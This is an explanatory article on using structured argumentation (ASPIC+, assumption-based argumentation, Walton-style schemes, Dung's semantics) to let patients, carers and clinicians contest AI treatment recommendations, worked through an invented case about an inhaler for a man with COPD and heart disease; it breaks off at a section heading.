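# Structured argumentation for explaining and contesting AI recommendations in clinical care

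## What it takes to question a clinical recommendation

Structured argumentation is a field of artificial intelligence and logic in which a program represents a claim and the reasons for and against it, then computes which reasons withstand the objections to them. Researchers have applied it to medical treatment, where guidelines can conflict and a patient or relative may have information that the software lacks. It is appealing because a person who disagrees with a recommendation can point to the particular reason they dispute.

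The recommendation comes from a clinical decision support system, a program that combines facts about a patient with stored medical knowledge to give advice on diagnosis or treatment. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) dates the first use of such programs to the 1980s. Today they commonly run inside the electronic health record and may produce a ranked list of possible diagnoses or a proposed course of treatment. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review from January 2026, describes their purpose as aiding clinicians, not replacing them. They can serve that purpose only if someone is in a position to disagree with their recommendations.

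The person with the best reason to disagree with a recommendation is often not a doctor. In the health-care literature, "care partner" usually means a family carer. *Reported roles of care partners in a specialized weaning centre* defines one as a person, often a relative, whom the patient chooses to support their care, and *A Web-Based Peer Support Network to Help Care Partners* also includes friends and neighbours. These people watch for symptoms and explain the patient's preferences to staff, so they notice things that never reach the medical record. But patients, nurses and doctors have objections too, so it is more useful here to define a care partner as anyone who shares in a patient's care and may question a recommendation.

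### A man with COPD and heart disease

Suppose a 65-year-old former smoker has mild chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition that persistently restricts airflow, along with cardiovascular disease and high blood pressure. He has had no exacerbations (sudden worsenings) in the past year. He scores 6 out of 40 on a standard symptom questionnaire and 1 on a breathlessness scale from 0 to 4. A decision support system recommends a short-acting beta-agonist, an inhaled drug that relaxes the muscle around the airways for a few hours. His wife knows he has recently had palpitations, and she is uneasy about a drug that can speed up the heart.

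The clinical details follow a test case that Domínguez, Prociuk and colleagues (*ROAD2H*, 2023) used to try out a decision support system with lung specialists at a Serbian hospital. The wife, the palpitations and the disagreement are invented. The case is an illustration, not treatment advice.

Suppose the recommendation comes from a model trained on past patients' records, and the screen shows a feature-importance chart beside it. The chart gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. SHAP is the most widely used method of this kind in COPD prediction studies, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Early Detection and Prediction of Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, a March 2026 review. It starts from the model's average output and divides the difference between that average and this patient's result among the inputs. With made-up numbers, the average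 score for the beta-agonist is 0.42. The patient's lack of exacerbations adds 0.18, his symptom score 0.14 and his breathlessness grade 0.09. His age subtracts 0.02 and his heart disease 0.06, which leaves a score of 0.75, higher than that of any other inhaler.

The wife learns from this that the heart disease counted slightly against the drug, but not why. Perhaps the training data showed that the cardiac risk is small at ordinary doses. Perhaps the data contained few men like her husband, or the doctors in it prescribed the inhaler out of habit. A value of −0.06 is compatible with all of these explanations. The doctor may notice a wrong entry in the chart, such as a symptom score of 16 typed in as 6, and correct it. Beyond that, he and the wife can say only that heart disease should have weighed more. They can't show that a premise is false or an inference is bad, because the chart contains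 only weights on variables.

In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) make the point a little more cautiously, writing that explanations that only relate inputs to outputs "cannot always" give grounds for a challenge. In their example, a bank refuses loans to anyone who isn't continuously employed, and its rules count an applicant as continuously employed only if she has a job and has taken no career breaks. A feature chart would show an applicant who took parental leave that career breaks hurt her, but the rules would also show that the bank counts parental leave as a gap in employment, which she can call unfair.

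Counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the inputs would have changed the output, have a similar weakness. The wife might read that the system would have recommended a combination of two long-acting drugs if her husband's symptom score had been 10. This may well be true, but it assumes that the present recommendation is right for a man who scores 6, which is what she doubts.

### Contestability

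A system is contestable if people can challenge its outputs on stated grounds and have them corrected when the challenge succeeds. Leofante and colleagues list four requirements. The system must provide explanations. The challenger must have grounds, meaning evidence or a reason that bears on the explanation. The system must be capable of redress, so that a successful challenge changes something. The two sides must also be able to interact, so that each can respond to the other.

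For the inhaler, the explanation might be a rule that patients with mild airflow obstruction should have a short-acting beta-agonist. The explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the output. Otherwise, the wife will waste her effort disputing a reason that played no part. Her grounds are the palpitations, which are missing from the record. Redress could mean withdrawing the recommendation for her husband or adding an exception to the rule. Interaction could be as simple as a form where she enters her objection and sees what becomes of it. A hospital that offered her the rule and the form but had no means of changing the recommendation would only be collecting complaints.

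Leofante and colleagues also distinguish three possible targets for her objection: the output, the reasoning that led to it for this patient, and the model as a whole. They concede that nobody needs an explanation to object to an output. For example, the wife can simply insist that he should not have this inhaler. But she needs an explanation to dispute the reasoning or the model, because otherwise she cannot see what she is disputing.

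Contesting a recommendation takes more than getting an explanation of it. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions from companies, universities, public bodies and individuals on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, and used them to set out the steps of a challenge. A person learns that a decision has been made, receives an explanation, finds a way to object, and gets a review that confirms or changes the outcome. The wife may get a clear answer when she asks why the system chose this drug, but she has not contested the choice unless someone has to consider her reply.

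A doctor can instead override the recommendation by closing the window and prescribing another inhaler, and the patient may be better off for it. But the doctor has given no reason that anyone could check, and the system will make the same recommendation for the next patient with the same record. Lyons and colleagues mention overriding only briefly, noting that earlier researchers let users override low-stakes outputs by adjusting a rating. Their conception of contestability requires a review process, and an override can happen without one.

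Most of the submissions they read pictured contestation as an appeal after the event. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists wanted the existing channels for medical complaints to remain the main route. That seems sensible for a serious injury and hopeless for a choice of inhaler, which nobody will take to an ombudsman. Appeals can also leave the source of the trouble untouched. Under Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, known as "robo-debt", a tribunal overturned individual debts while the system kept issuing new ones, and the government conceded that the scheme was unlawful only after a class action. A few submissions from the health sector considered a different arrangement, in which clinicians contest an output within the system itself. Structured argumentation is an attempt to build that arrangement, and to open it to people other than clinicians. (Whether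 anyone has a legal right to it is a separate matter.)

### The parts of an argument

Somebody has to lay the recommendation out as an argument before anyone can dispute it. The usual starting point is still the six-part layout that the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed in *The Uses of Argument* (1958).

| Part | Its job | In the case of the inhaler |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion on offer | This man should have a short-acting beta-agonist |
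| Data | The facts of the case | Mild airflow obstruction, a symptom score of 6, no exacerbations in a year |
| Warrant | The general rule that leads from the data to the claim | Patients with few symptoms and a low risk of exacerbations should start on a short-acting beta-agonist |
| Backing | The grounds for trusting the warrant | Clinical guidelines and the studies behind them |
| Qualifier | How firmly the claim holds | "Presumably" |
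| Rebuttal | The circumstances in which the warrant fails | Unless his heart disease makes the drug too risky |

Once the argument is in this form, the doctor can see that the backing doesn't fully support the warrant. For patients with few symptoms and a low risk of exacerbations, BMJ Best Practice recommends either a short-acting or a long-acting bronchodilator (a drug that opens the airways), with a preference for long-acting ones unless breathlessness is very occasional. If this man is breathless most days, the warrant is too broad and the claim is in doubt, whatever the state of his heart.

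The wife's objection belongs under rebuttal, and it has some support. The rules that Domínguez and colleagues wrote from a 2017 COPD guideline include a caution that beta-agonists could increase the risk of rhythm disturbances in patients with cardiovascular disease. They also include an alternative, a short-acting muscarinic antagonist, which opens the airways through a different mechanism. *Cardiovascular Risk During the 90-Day Vulnerable Window After COPD Exacerbations*, a 2026 review, cites a British analysis in which a first prescription of a short-acting beta-agonist was associated with about twice the risk of major cardiovascular events, compared with the muscarinic drug. *Pharmacologic pitfalls in heart failure*, a 2025 expert consensus document, links inhaled beta-agonists to heart attacks, sudden cardiac death and worsening heart failure.

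It is less clear how much this should worry her. The evidence is largely observational, and some of the association may arise because heart failure makes people breathless, which leads them to use an inhaler. In addition, the consensus document is about heart failure, which is not in this man's record. *Ischemic Heart Disease during Acute Exacerbations of COPD*, a 2018 review, reports that clinicians regard these drugs as safe at standard doses in stable COPD.

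Guidelines don't settle the matter either. The Global Initiative for Chronic Obstructive Lung Disease (GOLD) publishes the international guidance on the condition. Its *Pocket Guide to COPD Diagnosis, Management, and Prevention* (2025) lists comorbidities, side-effects and the patient's preference among the factors that should guide a first prescription. But the guide's chapter on patients with several illnesses states that those illnesses "should not alter COPD treatment". The wife could accurately cite one passage and the doctor the other.

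### Attack and defence

Toulmin's layout shows where an objection goes but gives no procedure for deciding whether the claim still holds. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung supplied one, in which a claim is acceptable if its attackers can be answered. One argument attacks another by giving a reason against its premise, inference or conclusion. *Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022) explains Dung's insight that, under certain conditions, one can judge which arguments to accept from the pattern of attacks alone, without examining their content. Let A be the argument for the inhaler. B attacks A on the grounds that the patient has heart disease and the drug can disturb the heart's rhythm. C attacks B on the grounds that the drug is safe at standard doses in stable COPD. Nothing attacks C, so we accept C and reject B, and A is acceptable again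 because C has defended it. The patient's wife then adds D, which attacks C on the grounds that the reassurance is about patients in general, and her husband has new palpitations that nobody has investigated. Nothing attacks D, so we now reject C, accept B again and reject A, although she never attacked the recommendation directly. People seem to reason in roughly this way. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, confidence in a claim dropped when a counterargument appeared and recovered when a third argument attacked the counterargument.

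### From Fox's systems to language models

Medical software listed reasons for and against options before Dung's paper appeared. In the late 1980s John Fox, a researcher at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, and his collaborators worked on the Oxford System of Medicine, a decision aid for general practitioners. It assembled arguments for and against each diagnosis or treatment, so its builders did not need a numerical probability for everything. In the 1990s Fox's group developed PROforma, a language for writing guidelines as tasks that a computer can carry out. It also represents a decision as a set of options with arguments for and against each. The reasons in these systems were mostly for or against an option, and Dung's framework added a general account of how one reason can counter another.

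Later systems included more back-and-forth argument. *Logic Programming on Knowledge Graph Networks And its Application in Medical Domain* (2026) describes REACT, in which a physician develops a treatment plan and the software argues against it. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) cites earlier work on topics ranging from the viability of organs for transplant to treatment plans for patients with several diseases. Most of these projects required people to write down the medical knowledge by hand. Domínguez and colleagues found this slow even for selected parts of one guideline, because it required both experienced clinicians and knowledge engineers.

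*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a large language model writes the arguments and formal argumentation provides the structure for judging them. ArgMed-Agents (2024) organises clinical discussions around templates for common kinds of argument. In Argumentative LLMs (2024) and the later ArgRAG, a deterministic program called a solver makes the final decision by computing how strong each argument is, given the arguments that attack and support it. Users of both systems can add, weaken or delete an argument and see how the outcome changes. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (March 2026) applied a related method to treatment choices for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, but left user studies to future work.

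*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, August 2026) proposes argumentation as the basis for systems that present competing hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, instead of making a single recommendation. Fox's group was building something similar for general practitioners almost forty years earlier.

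## Writing clinical knowledge as arguments

Dung's framework represents arguments as points and attacks between them as arrows. Once someone has drawn the arrows, we can work out which arguments to accept, but the framework doesn't help anyone draw them. Structured argumentation also specifies what each argument contains. An author writes down facts and rules, a program chains them into arguments, and the contents of those arguments determine which ones attack which. Two formalisms for this, ASPIC+ and assumption-based argumentation, appear repeatedly in research on treatment decisions.

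### Facts, rules and trees

ASPIC+, which came out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007, is a framework for specifying argumentation systems. It leaves most of the choices to the person building the system. According to *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, a tutorial, the builder starts with a logical language in which every statement has a negation. The builder then writes a knowledge base and marks each entry as either an indisputable axiom or an ordinary premise that people can dispute. Next, the builder writes the inference rules. A strict rule (→) guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true, while a defeasible rule (⇒) only creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion. Finally, the builder names the defeasible rules so that people can argue about whether a particular rule applies.

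The case of the 65-year-old man might look like this:

| Label | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | Ordinary premise | A valid breathing test put his airflow obstruction in the mild range |
| f2 | Ordinary premise | He has few symptoms and has had no exacerbations in the past year |
| f3 | Ordinary premise | He has cardiovascular disease |
| s1 | Strict rule | Valid test in the mild range → mild obstruction |
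| d1 | Defeasible rule | Mild obstruction, few symptoms, no exacerbations ⇒ he should have the beta-agonist |
| d2 | Defeasible rule | Cardiovascular disease ⇒ the drug puts him at risk of a rhythm disturbance |
| d3 | Defeasible rule | Risk of a rhythm disturbance ⇒ he should not have the beta-agonist |

Doctors grade airflow obstruction by the result of this test, so s1 holds by definition. All the other rules have exceptions. Together, d2 and d3 express the caution about heart disease that Domínguez and colleagues found in their guideline.

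An argument in ASPIC+ is a tree of inferences. The smallest possible argument is a single entry from the knowledge base. If A₁, …, Aₙ are arguments whose conclusions match the premises of a rule, then putting that rule on top of them makes a larger argument, A₁, …, Aₙ → ψ or A₁, …, Aₙ ⇒ ψ, depending on the kind of rule. The smaller arguments remain inside it as sub-arguments. The argument for the inhaler, A, and the argument against it, B, come out as follows:

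- A₁: f1
- A₂: A₁ → his obstruction is mild (by s1)
- A₃: f2
- A₄: A₂, A₃ ⇒ he should have the beta-agonist (by d1)
- B₁: f3
- B₂: B₁ ⇒ the drug puts him at risk of a rhythm disturbance (by d2)
- B₃: B₂ ⇒ he should not have the beta-agonist (by d3)

### Three kinds of attack

Each tree has three sorts of weak point, and ASPIC+ has a kind of attack for each.

| Attack | Target | What a care partner might say | What the program needs |
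|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining | An ordinary premise | "That breathing test was faulty" | An argument that f1 is false |
| Undercutting | A defeasible inference | "That warning concerns high doses" | An argument that d2 does not apply here |
| Rebutting | The conclusion of a defeasible inference | "He should not have it" | An argument for the opposite conclusion, such as B |

The wording of a premise can decide whether an objection has any effect. Because f1 mentions a *valid* test, a faulty test makes it false. If the author had written only "his obstruction is mild", the wife would need an argument that it isn't mild, and a faulty test only leaves the severity unknown. If the author had instead written a defeasible rule leading from "the test read mild" to "the obstruction is mild", her complaint about the test would be an undercutting attack.

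The doctor's reply that the warning concerns high doses undercuts B at B₂. He doesn't dispute that the man has heart disease or that beta-agonists can disturb the heart, but he denies that these facts show the inhaler puts the man at risk at the dose on offer. The wife's point about the new palpitations undercuts the doctor's argument in turn. A rebuttal can also target an intermediate conclusion in the tree. If the man had used the same inhaler for years without trouble, someone could argue directly against B₂'s conclusion that it puts him at risk.

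Once A and B have an internal structure, they attack each other, because each uses a defeasible rule to reach the opposite of the other's conclusion. Which attack succeeds depends on preferences between them. An author who thinks that heart disease only suspends the usual advice can replace d3 with a rule that a risk of rhythm disturbance makes d1 inapplicable. B would then undercut A, and A would not attack B. However, the system would then contain only an objection to the argument that the man should have the drug, and no argument that he should avoid it. The phrase "use with caution" in a guideline could mean either of these, so somebody has to choose between them.

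Nobody can attack an axiom, a strict inference or the conclusion of a strict inference. If the premises of a strict rule are true, its conclusion must be true, so a person who doubts the conclusion has to attack something it depends on. Suppose the wife says, "It isn't mild, he can't get up the stairs." She can't use this to attack A₂, because "mild" there refers to a test result, but she can use it to attack f2, the claim that he has few symptoms.

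Strict rules also create extra work for the author. In the tutorial's example, a man wears a ring, so he is presumably married, but he is also a party animal, so he is presumably a bachelor. A strict rule states that a married man is not a bachelor. If the author ranks the party rule above the ring rule and leaves out the reverse of the strict rule, that a bachelor is not married, the program accepts both that he is a bachelor and that he isn't. Adding the reverse of every strict rule fixes this. For s1, the reverse is that if the patient's obstruction isn't mild, then he has no valid test in the mild range. This rule also gives the wife another way to challenge f1, since a second test with a worse result would now count as evidence against it.

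### Assumption-based argumentation

*A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* sets out a sparer formalism, usually shortened to ABA. It has only one kind of rule, and everything open to dispute goes into assumptions, which are statements that the author takes for granted until someone argues otherwise. Each assumption has exactly one contrary, the statement that counts against it. In ABA, the inhaler case might read:

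```
inhaler      ← mild, few_symptoms, usual_case
mild         ← mild_reading, test_valid
no_inhaler   ← at_risk
at_risk      ← heart_disease, warning_applies

Facts:        mild_reading, few_symptoms, heart_disease
Assumptions:  test_valid, usual_case, warning_applies
Contraries:   test_valid       is countered by  test_faulty
              usual_case       is countered by  no_inhaler
              warning_applies  is countered by  high_doses_only
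```

An argument is a claim that follows from the rules, together with the assumptions it needs. A becomes {test_valid, usual_case} ⊢ inhaler, and B becomes {warning_applies} ⊢ no_inhaler. One argument attacks another if and only if its claim is the contrary of one of the other's assumptions. B attacks A because no_inhaler is the contrary of usual_case. A does not attack B unless the author gives B an assumption whose contrary is inhaler.

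All three objections in the table above can still be made, but each is now an objection to an assumption. Each assumption can have only one contrary, but any number of rules can lead to that contrary. For example, a test could be faulty because the man coughed through it or because nobody had calibrated the machine.

What I would expect a care partner to like about ABA

 is the short list of things to dispute: A rests on two assumptions, and anyone who wants to overturn it must argue against one of them. Everything outside that list is closed, though. The version above enters the man's symptoms and heart disease as facts, and an argument that uses no assumptions is immune to attack. The tutorial's advice is to enter as a fact only what nobody could argue about, and very little in a medical record meets that standard.

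The tutorial concentrates on the "flat" form of ABA because the available algorithms required it. This form adds a further restriction that no rule may have an assumption as its conclusion. A nurse therefore can't use a calibration certificate to establish the assumption test_valid, only to counter an argument that the test was faulty.

ASPIC+ is closer to how guidelines are written, since most of their advice holds "usually", and anyone can question a named rule for a reason its author didn't foresee. However, the author has more decisions to make and more ways to get them wrong. ABA is simpler to inspect and compute with, but the author must add an assumption to every rule that might have an exception, and must encode preferences in the rules. The ABA+ extension handles preferences, and *EQRbot* (Castagna, Garton and colleagues, 2023) cites work that applies it to conflicting guidelines.

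### Schemes and critical questions

Argumentation schemes give authors some guidance that neither formalism provides on which rules to write. They come from the philosopher Douglas Walton's work on everyday reasoning. A scheme is a template for a common kind of argument, with slots for the details. Dietz, Kakas and Michael (2022), in *Argumentation*, reduce a scheme to a link between premises and a position. Each scheme usually comes with critical questions about where such an argument tends to go wrong.

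One scheme covers claims made by someone in a position to know. For example, a wife is in a position to know whether her husband has palpitations, and she says he does, so presumably he does. ASPIC+ represents this scheme as a defeasible rule with variables in place of the wife and the palpitations. A doctor may ask whether she is in a position to know or whether she said it, and a negative answer to either question undermines a premise. He may also ask whether she is credible, in which case a negative answer undercuts the inference.

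*Argumentation schemes for clinical decision support* (Sassoon, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2021) treats a question about an argument as pointing to a possible counterargument, which somebody still has to make. On another view, asking the question is already a challenge, and the person who made the argument must withdraw it until they have answered. The paper's approach keeps a program from stalling on every unanswered question, but it also means that a worried relative who asks "could this hurt his heart?" changes nothing unless she or the knowledge base can supply a reason to think so.

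### Schemes for choosing a treatment

Sassoon and colleagues wrote their schemes for CONSULT, a project that built a decision support tool for patients with several chronic conditions, their carers and their clinicians. Their examples concern stroke patients who need to lower their blood pressure. They started from a general scheme for deciding what to do, which has 16 critical questions. Earlier work on organ transplants had suggested that such general schemes were too generic for clinicians, so they used a specialised one with four questions. Here is that scheme, filled in for the man with COPD:

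| Part of the scheme | In the case of the inhaler |
|---|---|
| Given the patient facts F | He is 65, with mild obstruction, few symptoms and cardiovascular disease |
| In order to realise the goal G | Relief of breathlessness |
| Treatment T promotes the goal G | A short-acting beta-agonist opens the airways |
| Therefore, T should be considered | The beta-agonist should be considered |

The conclusion is weaker than "he should have it". The scheme is for narrowing down the options, and the doctor and patient make the choice between them. The four critical questions are:

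1. Has the patient already tried this treatment without success?
2. Has it caused him side effects?
3. Do the facts about him include a contraindication?
4. Are there alternatives that achieve the same goal?

A "yes" to any of these questions produces another argument, usually from a different scheme. For this man, the fourth question brings in the short-acting muscarinic antagonist. The program fills in the same treatment scheme for that drug, and the two arguments attack each other because the drugs are alternatives. A "yes" to the first question would lead to an argument by analogy that this drug will probably fail because a similar one has failed the patient before. He has never used either inhaler, so the first and second questions produce no arguments.

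Sassoon and colleagues describe a case in which the second question matters more. Rachel is 60, has had a stroke and has high blood pressure. The program follows the British guideline for her age group and proposes a calcium-channel blocker, which her doctor prescribes. A few days later she comes back with a headache. If the doctor confirms that the drug caused it, the program uses the side-effect scheme to build an argument that attacks the argument for the drug, and it recommends the alternative, a thiazide-like diuretic. The side-effect scheme also has two critical questions. One is whether anything would relieve the side effect, which can set a new goal (pain relief) and start the treatment scheme again. The other is whether something else might explain the headache. If the doctor thinks so, the program turns his judgement into an argument against the side-effect argument, and both drugs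 remain possible.

### From symptoms to disease

These schemes apply after a clinician has made a diagnosis, but the one that Sassoon and colleagues use to trace Rachel's headache to its cause can also be used to reason from symptoms to a disease. Suppose the man with COPD has not yet had a breathing test. He smoked for decades, coughs most mornings and gets breathless on hills. COPD would explain this satisfactorily, and nobody has offered another explanation as good, so COPD is a plausible hypothesis.

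COPD causes breathlessness, but the rule infers COPD from breathlessness, so it has to be defeasible. The scheme's critical questions are how much better this explanation is than the alternatives, how far the diagnosis has progressed, and whether to run more tests before drawing a conclusion. A nurse might notice that the patient has swollen ankles and sleeps propped up on pillows. Heart failure would explain both those signs and the breathlessness, so she has an argument against the premise that no other explanation is as good. The obvious next step is to test his breathing and his heart.

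A patient can have both heart failure and COPD, so it is an easy mistake to make the two diagnoses attack each other, as the two inhalers do. Evidence for heart failure will then count as evidence against COPD, and one diagnosis may be missed in a patient who has both.

If the diagnosis is the conclusion of an argument, that argument becomes a sub-argument of every treatment argument that relies on the diagnosis. The nurse who attacks the diagnosis therefore also attacks the case for the inhaler, without having to mention it. If the author enters "COPD" as an axiom, she cannot attack the diagnosis or, through it, the case for the inhaler.

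### Objections that the author did not foresee

One worry with this approach is that people can only attack what somebody has written down. Suppose the doctor's argument that the drug is safe at standard doses leaves out the premise that the man will keep to a standard dose. His wife may know that he'll use the inhaler every time he feels short of breath, but she can't undermine a premise that isn't there. In ASPIC+ she could still undercut the inference if the author has named the rule, and in ABA she could object if the rule contains a general assumption such as usual_case. Either way, she first has to work out what is missing, because the screen doesn't show it.

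Critical questions should help with this, but a fixed list has gaps. None of the four questions in the treatment scheme covers whether the facts about the patient are true, so the list has no place for the objection that a breathing test was faulty. The general scheme does have a place for it, because its first question is whether the believed circumstances are true. Sassoon and colleagues assume that diagnosis and monitoring are already in order, which is a reasonable way to limit a research project but leaves out one of the most likely objections.

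The wife's worry about her husband's heart also fits the list badly. Sassoon and colleagues distinguish a side effect, which the patient has experienced on the drug, from a contraindication, which is known in advance and rules the drug out. Her husband hasn't taken the drug, and the guideline's caution doesn't rule it out. If the author treats the caution as a contraindication anyway, nothing on the list would prompt the doctor to reply that the warning concerns high doses, because the contraindication scheme has no critical questions.

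Sassoon and colleagues drew their schemes from interviews with a single general practitioner, and they say that a comparison with other doctors' reasoning may show a need for more schemes or questions. The rules can also have gaps. In the published part of their knowledge base, one rule covers patients under 55 and another covers patients over 55, following the guideline's wording, so a patient who is exactly 55 matches neither. Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, point out that argumentative explanations presuppose a knowledge base of rules and concepts. If the vocabulary has no term for palpitations, no rule can mention them and no one can raise them.

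The natural reply is that users can add arguments of their own. Sassoon and colleagues allow for this: the program can answer a critical question from its knowledge base, or a person can construct the answer. I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but

 how much it asks of the user depends on what the author has prepared. If the knowledge base already has a rule that new palpitations cancel the general reassurance about standard doses, the wife only has to report the palpitations. If it has no such rule, someone must write one. That person has to know that palpitations matter, and also that the reassurance is the thing to attack. The wife has the fact and the doctor or nurse has the medical knowledge, so they would probably have to build the argument together.

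A system could let her enter "he should not have it" as a premise, without constructing an argument for it. But ASPIC+ counts a single premise as a complete argument, and one of the standard ways of ranking arguments places those that use no defeasible rules above those that do, so her bare assertion would override the guideline. The system's author therefore has to restrict what users can enter, or require them to give a reason, which means they must construct an argument after all. A standard consultation in Britain's National Health Service lasts ten minutes. The patients, carers and clinicians in the CONSULT project's focus groups already thought that was too short for making sense of the data and discussing the options.

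## Deciding which arguments stand

The rules for the man with COPD produce argument A, that he should have the beta-agonist, and argument B, that he should not, because of the risk to his heart's rhythm. A solver first works out which attacks succeed, then looks for sets of arguments that someone could accept together without contradiction.

### From attack to defeat

An attack that succeeds is called a defeat. Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, define it for ASPIC+ roughly as follows: X defeats Y if X attacks Y and Y does not rank above X. If X attacks only a sub-argument of Y, X is compared with that sub-argument instead. Nobody has ranked A and B yet, so each defeats the other.

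Rankings affect rebuttals and most undermining attacks, but an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of ranking. For example, an object that looks red is presumably red, unless a red light is shining on it. Pointing out the light gives a reason not to draw the inference, and it would make no sense to reply that the rule about looking red ranks higher.

This affects what a care partner can achieve. If the wife undermines a premise by arguing that the breathing test was faulty, a system that ranks recorded tests above relatives' reports will discard her attack. If the doctor argues that the rhythm warning doesn't apply to occasional use, he undercuts an inference, and his attack succeeds unless somebody defeats his argument.

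### Sets of arguments that hold together

The solver now has a list of defeats. The definitions it uses to choose among the arguments all build on Dung's framework:

| Term | Definition | With A and B tied |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-free set | No member attacks another | ∅, {A}, {B} |
| Admissible set | Conflict-free, and its members defeat every argument that defeats one of them | ∅, {A}, {B} |
| Complete extension | Admissible, and includes every argument that it defends | ∅, {A}, {B} |
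| Preferred extension | An admissible set that no larger admissible set contains | {A} and {B} |
| Grounded extension | The smallest complete extension | ∅ |

The set {A} is admissible because A defeats its only attacker, and {B} is admissible for the same reason. Each preferred extension is therefore a defensible position. There may be several preferred extensions, but there is always exactly one grounded extension, which contains only what the solver can establish without choosing between conflicting arguments.

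The first row of the table refers to all attacks, including those that fail. In an example from Modgil and Prakken, an expert argues that a violin is a Stradivarius and therefore expensive, while a three-year-old argues that it isn't a Stradivarius. The expert ranks higher, so the child's attack fails. A solver that checked only for defeats (successful attacks), and missed the expert's direct reply to the child, could accept both arguments. Modgil and Prakken prove that under reasonable conditions an extension's conclusions never contradict one another, and no accepted argument rests on a rejected sub-argument.

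The grounded extension is easy to compute by hand:

1. Accept every argument that nothing defeats.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument defeats.
3. Accept every argument whose defeaters have all been rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Any argument left over is undecided.

With A and B tied, a solver that treats each argument as a single block accepts nothing in step 1 and stops. If the solver also counts the smaller arguments inside them, the grounded extension includes the claims that the man has mild obstruction, few symptoms and heart disease, and that the drug puts him at risk of a rhythm disturbance. It leaves out only the two conclusions about the inhaler, so the doctor and the wife can see exactly where they disagree.

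### Working through the inhaler case

Suppose the man and his doctor agree that safety matters more than relief of symptoms, so the author ranks B above A. A still attacks B but no longer defeats it, so the solver accepts B and rejects A.

The doctor then undercuts B by adding C, which says that the warning concerns high doses, not occasional use. Nothing defeats C, so the solver accepts it and rejects B. Only B defeated A, so the solver accepts A as well. Safety still ranks above relief, but no accepted argument now gives a reason to think this drug is unsafe for this man.

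His wife can reply with D, her point about the new palpitations, which undercuts C.

| Situation | Who defeats whom | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, no ranking | A and B defeat each other | ∅ | {A}, {B} |
| B ranks above A | B defeats A | {B} | {B} |
| The doctor adds C | C defeats B; B defeats A | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| The wife adds D | D defeats C; C defeats B; B defeats A | {B, D} | {B, D} |
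| The same four arguments, no ranking | D defeats C; C defeats B; A and B defeat each other | {D} | {A, D}, {B, D} |

In the earlier, simpler version, A did not attack B, so the palpitations were enough to defeat the recommendation. Here A and B attack each other, and without a ranking her evidence only restores a tie between them.

The result also depends on how the author words C. If C concluded that the drug poses no risk to the patient, it would rebut B's intermediate conclusion instead of undercutting the inference. The solver would then have to compare the doctor's reassurance with the guideline's caution, and the caution would prevail if the author had already ranked cautions above reassurances.

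### Where rankings come from

The rankings used to decide between arguments can come from the guideline itself. *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation* (Čyras and Oliveira, 2019) uses the Transition-based Medical Recommendation model, which grades each recommendation as "must" (1), "should" (0.5), "may" (0), "should not" (−0.5) or "must not" (−1). Rankings can also come from a general policy, such as putting safety first, or from the people involved. Čyras and Oliveira let the patient rank actions and the clinician rank goals, and they want both rankings to come out of a conversation between the two.

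These are mostly rankings of rules, premises or recommendations, but ASPIC+ needs a ranking of whole arguments. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) names the weakest-link and last-link principles as two of the most popular ways to derive one. Under the weakest-link principle, an argument is only as strong as its weakest rule (*Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, 2017). Under the last-link principle, only the last defeasible rule before the conclusion counts.

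Which argument wins can depend on which of the two principles is used. A uses one defeasible rule, d1 (give the drug), and B uses two, d2 (heart disease means risk) and d3 (risk means no drug). Suppose the author ranks d3 highest because it protects the patient, d1 next, and d2 lowest because the evidence for it is largely observational. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone accepts the facts about the patient, so the author enters them as axioms.

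Under the last-link principle, the solver compares d1 with d3, and B wins. Under the weakest-link principle, the solver compares the sets of all defeasible rules in each argument, and Modgil and Prakken give two ways to do this. In the "elitist" comparison, a set is weaker if it contains one rule that ranks below every rule in the other set. B contains d2, so B is weaker and A wins. In the "democratic" comparison, a set is weaker if each of its rules ranks below some rule in the other set. A's only rule ranks below d3, so A is weaker and B wins.

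A and B defeat each other again if the author enters the facts as ordinary premises of equal rank. In that case, the weakest-link principle counts an argument as weaker only if both its premises and its rules are weaker, and neither argument has weaker premises.

None of these answers is a mistake, but each has a drawback. Under the last-link principle, an argument that ends in a strong safety rule can win even if its claim about risk is poorly supported. Under the elitist weakest-link principle, a safety warning can lose because the evidence behind it is thin, as evidence about rare harms often is. TOAST, an online solver for ASPIC+, has a setting for choosing between last link and weakest link. Two hospitals could use the same guideline, patient record and ranking of rules, and still give this man opposite advice because their settings differ. Rotolo and Sartor, who use the last-link principle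 for legal rules, treat the preference between two rules as part of the explanation for the outcome. A doctor who wants to challenge the advice would also need to know which principle was used to compare the arguments.

### ROAD2H: extensions as care plans

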